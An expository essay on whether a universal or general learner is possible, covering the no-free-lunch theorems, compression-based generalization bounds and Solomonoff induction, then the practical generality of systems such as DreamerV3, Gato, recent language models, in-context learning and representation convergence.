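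Hardness results of this kind usually assume that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) observes that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits expected if P equaled NP. P ≠ NP may well be true, but it concerns the hardest cases, and practical problems are often easier.

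In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. The argument challenges the view that no physical process can produce human intelligence. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, whose claim is about learning from recorded behaviour. Evolution did not use a dataset of human behaviour, and it had billions of years.

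Van Rooij and colleagues insist that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a method that is known to succeed, and Guerzhoy agrees that no method has been proven to succeed. He also leaves open whether human behaviour is tractable to learn. That depends on whether some learner has an inductive bias, or built-in preference among possible predictions, that suits human behaviour as the bias of convolutional networks suits photographs. A proof of impossibility would have to rule out every such learner, and a theorem about arbitrary distributions cannot do that.

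## Whether any learning method can work on every problem

Parity and encryption are hard to learn because finding the right function takes too much computation. But even with unlimited computing time, a learner can't tell from its examples alone which function is right. However many examples it has seen, many functions fit all of them but disagree about the ones it hasn't seen. David Hume made this point about nature in 1748. The sun has risen every day so far, but it doesn't logically follow that it will rise tomorrow.

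### Counting the functions that fit

The no-free-lunch theorems are a mathematical version of Hume's point. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. In it, a function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that the function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and must predict what it returns for 0.

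The three observations fit 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion), because 16 inputs remain unseen and each could have any of 19 values. Of these functions, 19^15 (about 15 quintillion) return 0 for input 0, since the values for the other 15 unseen inputs can still vary. The same number return 1, 2 or any other value, so all 19 answers are equally common among the functions that fit, even though most people would guess 0.

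The same argument works for any finite problem. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already seen:

functions that fit the data = k^(n−m)

functions that fit the data and return a given value at a new input = k^(n−m−1)

If every function that fits the data counts equally, any prediction for an unseen input is right for 1/k of them, where k is the number of possible outputs. This is no better than a blind guess. A more sophisticated learner can't improve on it, because it gets the same data whichever of these functions is the true one.

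Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the result with someone who predicts each morning for three days, based on the previous days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right every day in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last, so a rule that expects the past to continue has the same overall record across the eight histories as a rule that expects the opposite.

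David Wolpert, who published theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because the average gives equal weight to every possible world, and in nearly all of them the unseen values have nothing to do with the seen ones. Averaging this way assumes from the start that learning is impossible, and Wolpert gave no good reason for that assumption.

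They still accept a weaker claim that doesn't rely on averaging. For every method that works from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and another method does well, perhaps simply because the other method has the right answer built in. So no fully specified procedure can learn every distribution of data, even with unlimited computing power. The template can, but only in the trivial sense that someone could fill its slots with the answer.

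Why does 0 seem such a good guess? Consider a rival to the function f(x) = x:

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so g fits the data perfectly, but it returns 9 for input 0. Counting the functions in each family does not favor f over g. There are only 361 straight lines, while there are 130,321 cubic functions, enough that some cubic will fit almost any three points, but g also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². That family looks contrived to a person, though nothing in the data distinguishes it from the straight lines. The preference for f is an inductive bias that the learner must supply.

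### Past problems do not settle the next one

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that the past success of straight lines is no reason to expect them to work on the next problem. There are 19^19 functions of the kind in their example, so each can be given a number. A series of learning problems is then itself a function, from each problem's position in the series to the number of its correct solution. Someone who knows the complete solutions to the first hundred problems has seen a hundred values of this larger function. Among all the series that fit those values, every solution to the next problem is still equally common.

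They also apply the argument to evolution, imagining an infinite population in which each creature is born with one function wired in and every function is equally common. Each day the creatures are tested on one input, and only those that return the right value survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those inputs correctly. If the fourth test is on 0, one survivor in 19 passes, which is exactly the rate expected by chance. Selection has removed the creatures that failed earlier tests without making the rest any better at new ones.

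Real evolution evidently did better. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that its starting population was not uniform, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. This would have made functions with simple circuits more common from the beginning. If so, the first bias came from physics, and selection could build on it.

Similarly, pretraining can give a network a strong and useful bias for later tasks, but the untrained network already needed some bias to generalize beyond the pretraining data.

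### Methods that need a model as well as data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think much of the confusion comes from treating every learning method as data-only, meaning a fixed rule that turns data into predictions. Many standard methods are model-dependent, meaning they also need a model as input. Statisticians use "model" for a set of candidate functions, while machine learning engineers use it for the single fitted function; the statistical sense applies here. To use least squares, for instance, someone must first choose a set of functions to fit, such as straight lines or parabolas.

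The bias is in the set of candidates, so the method of choosing among them can have a general justification. For any set that isn't too flexible, choosing the candidate with the lowest training error will, given enough data, probably find one that is nearly the best in the set. Choosing the candidate with the highest training error has no such guarantee. This is a reason to prefer the first method that doesn't depend on any assumption about which functions are more likely to occur in nature. The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because even the best candidate in the set may perform poorly.

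Deep learning as a template is model-dependent in this sense, because someone has to supply the architecture. Once the architecture and every other open choice are fixed, it is a data-only method, so the no-free-lunch result applies to it.

But the distinction applies imperfectly to deep networks, because the guarantee requires a set of candidate functions with limited flexibility. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, and popular networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) that a network this flexible could have fitted anything, so its good fit to the training data guarantees nothing about new data. Yet the same networks classified new images well when trained on the real labels. Their useful bias must therefore come partly from how the architecture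 and training make some functions that fit the data more likely than others, and not only from which functions the architecture excludes.

### Real data are compressible

The usual answer to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real-world problems aren't drawn uniformly at random. Kolmogorov complexity makes this precise. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a chosen programming language. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but the shortest program for a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the list of results.

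Few strings have short programs. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n − k bits, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 20, that is fewer than one string in a million. A uniform average over all datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over datasets with no pattern to find.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) connect compression to learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. A classifier that predicts labels well can also compress them, because a label given probability p takes only about −log₂ p bits to store. If the classifier gives probability 0.9 to the correct answer for each of 10,000 yes-or-no labels, the labels take about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000, plus the space needed to describe the classifier. Random labels cannot be compressed this way, so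 with enough examples, no classifier of limited size predicts them noticeably better than guessing.

Goldblum and colleagues tested real labels by training networks on tables from several domains and on two well-known image collections, then compressing the networks. In most cases, the compressed network and the coded labels together took much less space than the plain list of labels. They could reject the hypothesis that the image labels were random with extreme confidence.

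They then tested whether an architecture's bias suits data it was not designed for. They turned tables, such as records of airline delays and of clicks on advertisements, into small pictures with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on them. Convolutional networks are built for data in which neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for arbitrary columns, but they still predicted the labels of new rows well.

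They also measured the bias of language models, using number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) · i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. GPT-3 might have learned the bias from human text. But GPT-2, an earlier model, had a similar bias before any training, when its weights were random. It generated repetitive strings of ten symbols, such as 0101010101, far more often than irregular ones. The GPT-2 result is more relevant to the counting argument, which requires a bias that doesn't come from data.

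The experiment with untrained networks, however, concerns a very modest kind of simplicity, since repeating two symbols is much easier than running an arbitrary short program. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can't carry out many simple algorithms because their computation per input is limited, and ordinary training fails to learn parity even though a short program can compute it. Deep networks are therefore biased towards only some simple functions.

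### Preferences instead of prohibitions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a soft inductive bias for building a learner that can represent almost anything but still favours simple answers. Such a bias favours some solutions without ruling out the others, whereas the shared weights of a convolutional layer are a hard restriction that rules some solutions out.

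Wilson's main example is a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power. Fitted without any restraint, it can wiggle through every data point and predict badly in between. Instead of banning the high powers, one can charge for them:

loss = error on the data + Σ γ^j · w_j²

Here w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient for x¹⁰ adds 1,024 times as much to the penalty as an equally large constant term. If the points lie on a straight line, that line has the smallest penalty of any good fit. If they follow a complicated curve, the higher powers reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. Wilson fitted three kinds of data with training sets of different sizes. A polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty always did at least as well as an unpenalised one of degree 2 or 15.

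Similarly, vision transformers have no built-in rule that a shifted object is the same object, yet after training they can respond to shifts more consistently than convolutional networks, according to a 2023 study that Wilson cites.

A theorem explains why a huge set of candidates need not be a problem. With probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (K(h|A) log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

- R(h) is the expected loss of the trained network h on new examples from the same source.
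- R̂(h) is its average loss on the n training examples.
- Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 if a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0.
- K(h|A) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h, given the architecture A. The factor log 2 converts bits to natural logarithms.
- δ is the accepted risk that an unrepresentative sample makes the bound false.

The proof starts with one function chosen before seeing the data. The probability that its training loss is below its expected loss by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²/Δ²). The bound has to hold for all functions at once, so the proof divides the allowed failure probability δ among them. A function whose program has K bits gets the share δ · 2^(−K), and with a suitable encoding of programs these shares add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−2nε²/Δ²) equal to the share and solving for ε gives the square-root term. Simpler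 functions, which have shorter programs, get larger shares and therefore tighter bounds. The number of functions the network could represent doesn't appear in the formula.

Nobody can compute K exactly, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the network is an upper limit on K, apart from a small correction. Suppose a network trained on a million examples compresses to 10 kilobytes, and δ is 1%. The square-root term is then about 0.17, so the error rate on new examples is at most 17 percentage points above the training error. At 100 kilobytes the term is 0.53, and at a megabyte it exceeds 1, which makes the bound useless. Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds even for language models with billions of parameters, but only by compressing the models very aggressively.

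The theorem also holds when the data has no patterns, but then it tells us nothing useful. If a network has memorised n random yes-or-no labels, any program for it must be roughly n bits long, and the square-root term is at least about √(log 2 / 2), or 0.59. The bound then allows an error rate of 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as a gap in the explanation. The older theory proved that training error is a reliable guide when the *set* of candidates has limited flexibility, even if each candidate is very complicated. Newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the single function that training finds. They argue that no theorem connects this simplicity to good predictions without a further assumption about the problem, which the word "simplicity" hides. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but an engineer can still compress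 a particular network and use the bound to certify it without assuming that the world is simple. The bound does not explain why a compressible network fitted the data.

A preference for simplicity can also mislead a network. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A learner that compresses its data should use colour when it has few examples, because the colour rule is short to describe. With more examples, the rule's mistakes add up, and the digit's shape becomes worth learning. In a second version, the pictures contained watermarks that were laborious to memorise but predicted the answer very well. Networks with enough data switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks, which would mislead them on pictures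 from elsewhere. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched clues closely matched the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.976. The shortest description of the training data therefore does not always use the rule that people had in mind.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose the learning method for each problem, although people often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to choose by hand. If the program tries 100 million methods on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, the winner's true error rate has a more than 99% chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its measured one (the formula above gives a smaller gap of about 2.4). The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of methods. A hundred million training runs would be too expensive in practice, but the calculation makes the distinction between one algorithm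 and a family less clear, because a family with an automatic selector is also a single procedure.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed what is still the leading formal candidate for a universal learner. It predicts a sequence of bits by consulting every possible program at once and giving more weight to shorter ones:

M(x) = Σ w_i · ν_i(x)

Here ν_i(x) is the probability that program i assigns to the sequence x, and w_i is the program's starting weight, roughly 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. To predict the next bit, one compares M for the sequence followed by 0 with M for the sequence followed by 1. Programs that predict badly lose influence as the sequence grows.

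The guarantee follows from the formula in one step. Because the sum includes program i, M(x) is at least w_i · ν_i(x). Taking logarithms to base 2 and reversing the sign gives:

total loss of M ≤ total loss of program i + length of program i

If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence well, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that program over the whole sequence, or an average of a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions. This holds wherever the sequence came from. The result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it guarantees only that Solomonoff induction does nearly as well as the best program. For example, neither Solomonoff induction nor any program predicts coin flips well.

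Unfortunately, no computer can run it. Some programs compute for ever without producing another bit, and no general method can identify them all in advance, so one never knows whether the sum is complete. Cleverer engineering can't solve this, as an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam from 1963 shows. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version:

1. Take any predictor that a computer can run.
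2. Ask it for the probability of the next bit, and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half.
3. Repeat this for ever.

These steps are themselves a program, so the resulting sequence is computable. But the predictor never learns it, because it predicts every bit incorrectly. So even if the world contained only computable patterns and running time were unlimited, no computable method could learn all of them. Extending the predictor to handle this sequence would not solve the problem, because the same steps would then generate another sequence that the improved predictor could not learn.

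The guarantee also depends on the programming language, because the language determines which programs are short. Defenders point out that an interpreter of fixed length can run programs from one general-purpose language in any other, so the choice of language changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a constant. That constant becomes negligible as the data grows, but for a particular finite dataset it can be arbitrarily large. In a language with a built-in command for the cubic function g, g would have a shorter program than f(x) = x, and a learner that favoured short programs would predict 9 instead of 0.

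Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, give figures for a much simpler kind of language. There are 65,536 ways to sort things into two groups by four yes-or-no features. A logical language with nine operators can describe each of them in at most eight symbols. With "not both" as the only operator, some descriptions need 16 symbols, and with only "or" and "not", some need 35. They add that the constant doesn't remove the choice in practice, because different ways of encoding the same concepts as bits can change which ones count as simpler.

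### Do frontier systems approximate it?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language, and they ask Goldblum and colleagues what "low complexity" is relative to. Their own answer is to replace simplicity with accessibility. A learner has what they call an information vantage point, which consists of all the software, data and other information it can draw on. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for a program with internet access a short command retrieves it. They therefore give Solomonoff induction access to all this information, written q, and count a program as short if it is short from there. They prove that, for any rival predictor p and any data x:

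loss of M with q − loss of p ≤ information about x in p that is not in q + a constant

A rival can beat the learner by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacked, such as next year's sports results. No short program can create such information from nothing. The learner's predictions may still be poor, but no realistic alternative would be much better.

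They also write that "there is evidence to suggest that frontier AI systems roughly approximate" this ideal. Some of the evidence concerns untrained networks. Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that networks with random weights compute easily compressible functions far more often than others. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that in a wide network, an unexpectedly large share of the possible weight settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Even a random search for weights that fit the data would therefore tend to find a simpler function.

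The behavior of trained systems provides other evidence. Transformers that write out their steps come closer to running arbitrary programs, and some researchers have argued that in-context learning resembles Solomonoff's method. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter, trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction on new sequences, using only the output of randomly generated programs as data. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the synthetic data cannot fully explain the networks' success on unseen inputs, since the no-free-lunch theorems apply to these data too. The networks must have had a suitable bias before training.

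They call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs. None of the evidence compares a frontier system directly with Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable.

Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that "approximates" means very little here. Any method that a computer can run, however poor, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of programming language and time limit. Every computable approximation also loses universality, the one property that made the original attractive. He finds the result of Mingard and colleagues interesting, but as evidence of one particular bias, which happens to match a common file-compression algorithm. He would rather researchers find out which data that bias suits.

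The information vantage point partly answers this objection because it ties the language to what a learner can actually use. Without that restriction, every system would count equally well as approximating the ideal. But the restriction also makes the bias depend on who built the learner and what they knew. This is close to Sterkenburg's own view that a bias always comes from outside the data and suits some situations better than others. The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues describes a good ideal, but the claim that frontier systems approximate it is still a hypothesis. Parity is evidence against a strong form of that hypothesis, at least for networks trained from random weights, because a predictor close to the ideal would quickly find the short program that computes parity.

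The success of these systems may also be partly due to the people who prepared the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that datasets contain simple patterns partly because of how people classify, collect and standardise things. A collection of photographs sorted into cats, ships and lorries already reflects human ideas about which differences matter. They note that this explains less about internet text, which people mostly did not write for use as data.

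### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025, shortly before he left Meta, Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his argument that people seem general to themselves only because the problems they can think of are the ones they can grasp, and that there are many others they cannot imagine. He added that there are many mathematical arguments for this.

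Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he accused LeCun of making a fundamental category error by confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

In the counting example, a universal learner would have to predict correctly whichever of the 288 quintillion functions was the true one, which no machine or brain can do. A general learner only has to do well on the much smaller set of functions that come up in practice, and no theorem in this area rules that out. LeCun is right that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but nearly all the rest have no pattern that anyone could learn, so failing at them is a poor reason to deny that human intelligence is general.

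His remark is more troubling for problems that do have a pattern, but one that people overlook because of their biases. People choose the data and write the tests for AI systems, so a system could share these blind spots and still pass every test. It would still be generally intelligent by the usual definition, which takes human breadth as the standard.

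## How general deep learning systems are in practice

The theorems rule out a universal learner but not a general one, so only experiments can show how general deep learning systems are. The answer depends on what stays fixed when the task changes. Engineers can keep the code and settings and train a new network for each task, train one network to do many tasks, or test whether a trained network can do a new task presented in its input, without any change to its parameters.

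The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that much of the apparent generality comes from the label "AI", which people use for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate, match photographs of faces and generate text. Lumping these together suggests a single technology, which "creates the illusion of something that can learn flexibly". In her view they are separate, purpose-built systems, even if some use similar components.

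This objection is partly correct. AlphaZero's success at Go is not evidence that a chatbot can predict protein shapes, and some of Bender's examples, such as a translation system from 1993, did not use deep networks. Whether "purpose-built" is a fair description depends on the system.

### The same settings for every task

Reinforcement learning normally needs a lot of expert tuning for each new type of problem. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tried to remove that need. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, trains three networks together. A world model learns to predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. A critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and an actor chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn from short sequences generated by the world model, so they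 train on far more data than the agent's real experience provides.

Fixed settings usually fail because tasks produce numbers of very different sizes. One game may give a reward of 1 and another a reward of 1,000, and a learning rate that suits the first could make training on the second unstable. DreamerV3's networks therefore predict a compressed version of such quantities:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(|x| + 1)

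A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one. Negative numbers stay negative. The algorithm also divides the actor's estimated returns by their typical range when that range is greater than 1, so that a single setting can control how much the agent experiments, whatever the scale of the rewards.

DreamerV3 used one configuration to learn more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including 57 Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. Hafner and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best specialised methods. But on a version of the Atari benchmark limited to two hours of play, they set aside the leading method, EfficientZero, because it restarts levels early, which makes comparison hard.

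They then ran DreamerV3 on the video game Minecraft without further tuning. To get a diamond, a player must obtain 12 items in sequence, and most attempts fail long before the end. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, each using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier system needed 720 processors for the same time, even though it could also learn from recordings of human players. The team simplified the game by adding single commands for crafting and making blocks break faster. Although every run found diamonds, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally.

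Bender's word "purpose-built" fits DreamerV3 badly, since nobody redesigned it for Minecraft. It comes close to being one algorithm in the strict sense, although a few choices still varied, such as how often the agent trained on each recorded step, and images went through a different kind of network from numerical readings. When the team removed its stabilising techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, each was critical for some tasks and irrelevant to others. This suggests that DreamerV3 is general partly because it combines remedies for many specific problems.

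But the result is still many separate networks, and the one that plays Minecraft can't control a robot. Bender lists this case in her article as one notion of generalisation, in which people can apply an algorithm to different kinds of training data but each resulting system is specialised. The 150 tasks are also more alike than they seem, because each is a game or simulation that returns a numerical reward and that a computer can restart at will.

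### One network for many tasks

In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks. They turned text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into one long sequence of tokens, and computed the loss only on the tokens the network was supposed to produce. With the same weights, Gato could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of the tasks. However, it learned mostly by imitating experts, and Hafner and colleagues point out that it could not improve by itself.

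Current language models can do a much wider range of tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several unrelated jobs. It turned a small USB keyboard with no public instructions into a games console by reading the code of the apps that control it. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas and then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning it is as good as most experts at many computer-based tasks but still much worse than people at others.

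Robotics tests Bender's claim more directly, because it allows a comparison with systems that really are purpose-built. In the RoboDojo benchmark, an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, its predecessor Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that the model also outperformed most systems designed specifically for robot control, and that its skills extend to robotics tasks it never explicitly trained on.

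So at least one system writes software, drafts business plans and moves robot arms with the same weights, and it outperforms many specialists at their own tasks. Bender's description was reasonable for most of the technologies on her list but is wrong about this one.

Her emphasis on purpose still helps explain these models, because their developers build them for many purposes at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the company trained its newest model to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. GPT-6.2 Astra had more than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate on a benchmark of legal assignments, but Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo. These differences suggest that much of the models' breadth comes from what each company chose to teach them. If it came only from a general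 ability to learn, two of the strongest models would probably have more similar strengths and weaknesses.

Several narrow networks can also help train a single broad one. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that learns to operate computer programs by trial and error. The researchers first trained one model on all the programs together, but it did worse than models that each specialised in one program. They then used the specialists' successful attempts as examples to train a single model, and gave that model further practice on all the programs. It outperformed both the first model and the specialists combined. The K2 Team took a similar approach when it merged five experts into one language model. One network can evidently hold many skills and benefit from combining them, but a single run of one procedure may be a poor way to train it.

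### Learning from the input

A trained language model can also learn a new task from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user supplies a few customer complaints, each marked with the department that should handle it, the model can usually sort the next complaint the same way. The parameters don't change, so whatever the model learns from the examples exists only in the values the network computes while processing that input.

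*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that a trained transformer behaves like any other learning algorithm. Its input is a small training set of examples, (x_1, y_1) through (x_N, y_N), followed by a new x, and its output is a predicted y for the new x. Ordinary least squares does the same job, but a mathematician devised it, whereas gradient descent found the procedure inside the network. The system therefore has two learning procedures. Gradient descent adjusts the weights over months of training, and the procedure it found runs in seconds whenever somebody uses the model.

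In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues tested this on a problem with a known best answer. For each training input, a program picked a random linear function with 20 coefficients, applied it to random points, and listed the points with their results:

y_i = w · x_i

The network had to predict y for one more point. Each input used new coefficients w, so memorising earlier ones did not help. Twenty examples normally give just enough equations to determine the 20 unknown coefficients, and least squares then predicts y perfectly. The trained transformer came very close to this accuracy on functions that were not in its training data.

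Von Oswald and colleagues proposed a mechanism in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022). Suppose one wanted to fit the coefficients by gradient descent, starting from w = 0, with half the average squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η. After one step on N examples:

w = (η / N) · Σ y_i x_i

The prediction for a new point x_q is therefore:

w · x_q = (η / N) · Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

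A simplified attention layer computes a sum of exactly this form. For each earlier position, it multiplies that position's entries by the current position's and adds the products to get x_i · x_q. It then scales each earlier value y_i in proportion to the result and adds up the scaled values. With suitable weights, one layer makes the same prediction as one step of gradient descent, without changing any parameters.

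Take the rule y = 3x, a learning rate of 1, and the examples (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The formula gives w = (3 + 3) / 2 = 3, so the prediction for an input of 2 is 6, which is correct. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), it gives w = (3 + 12) / 2 = 7.5 and a prediction of 15, which is far too high. A deeper network can correct this by taking more, smaller steps. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best setting of a one-layer network performs a single step of gradient descent, adjusted for how the inputs are spread out. Each additional layer can perform another step.

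Other small transformers seem to use different methods. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek and colleagues found that the predictions of trained networks resembled those of gradient descent in some conditions and, in others, those of ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

### Do large models work this way?

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes a much broader hypothesis, that training a transformer to predict the next token creates a gradient-based learner inside it. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimisation" in 2019 to describe an optimiser arising inside a trained model. Von Oswald and colleagues were more cautious in their earlier paper, where they expected their findings on simplified attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. They thought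 gradient descent might be one of many methods behind in-context learning.

Later theory supports that caution. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) studies a one-layer network that learns to continue sequences in which each item is a fixed linear function of the one before. If the data meet a certain condition, the trained network provably performs one step of gradient descent, but in general it does not perform ordinary gradient descent.

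A test on a real language model produced a more direct objection. The sum in the formula above doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so order should not affect a model that learns by gradient descent on all of them at once. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compared in-context learning in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with three versions of actual gradient descent on the same eight news-classification examples. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but weaker evidence against a version that uses each example only once, because the gradient methods in the comparison made up to 200 passes over the data and became less sensitive to order as they went on. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports theoretical work in which transformers that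 can use only earlier tokens carry out such a one-pass method, which may never reach the best answer.

The idea has since spread to reinforcement learning. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) prove that when models are given their own earlier answers with scores, attention can weight those answers by score much as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

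A transformer can therefore contain a second learning algorithm, and training does produce one on small, artificial problems. In-context learning works well in large models, but nobody has established which algorithm they use for it, or whether they use the same one for different tasks.

In 2023, Gruver and colleagues wrote series of measurements as digits separated by commas and had GPT-3 and Llama 2 continue the text. Nobody had trained these models to forecast, but they did about as well as specialised forecasting methods, or better, on several standard datasets. The researchers attributed this partly to the models' bias towards compressible patterns. GPT-4, though stronger in most respects, did worse than GPT-3, apparently because it split numbers into awkward pieces and because later training for other purposes had made it worse at judging uncertainty.

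Bender is most critical of the search for a learner as flexible as people. She considers it scientifically unsound because researchers have treated large datasets and collections of subtasks as proof of generality. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, avoids some of this problem by using small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by acting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% and quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. MindStudio, a software vendor, notes that the model ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, so its score isn't comparable with those of older models. It adds that the foundation does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Even so, a system that works out unfamiliar games as efficiently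 as people do is learning flexibly, at least in short tasks with a clear goal.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Bender's separate systems would have more in common than their components if they all ended up with the same internal picture of the world. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening. Their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, they all approximate the same underlying reality more closely, which would explain the similarities that Simon and colleagues cite. The name refers to Plato's view that the things people perceive are shadows of an ideal world.

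Researchers can compare two networks by giving them the same items in different forms, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. For each item, they find its ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. If four do, the item scores 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at language also agreed more closely with vision models. But the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

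High similarity scores can also arise by chance. Large networks tend to get higher scores on some measures even when their representations are unrelated, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores unrelated representations would get. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the increase with model size then largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. It remained for measures based on nearest neighbours, although the distances between those neighbours differed across networks. Gröger and colleagues called this more modest version of the hypothesis Aristotelian.

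Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) criticize the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showing that applying it to the best match among many layers can remove the trend in overall similarity. They conclude that convergence of the overall arrangement remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for some convergence as overwhelming, but reports no consensus about what the networks converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests the more cautious reading that different models may approach a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their data, without claiming that a single reality lies behind it.

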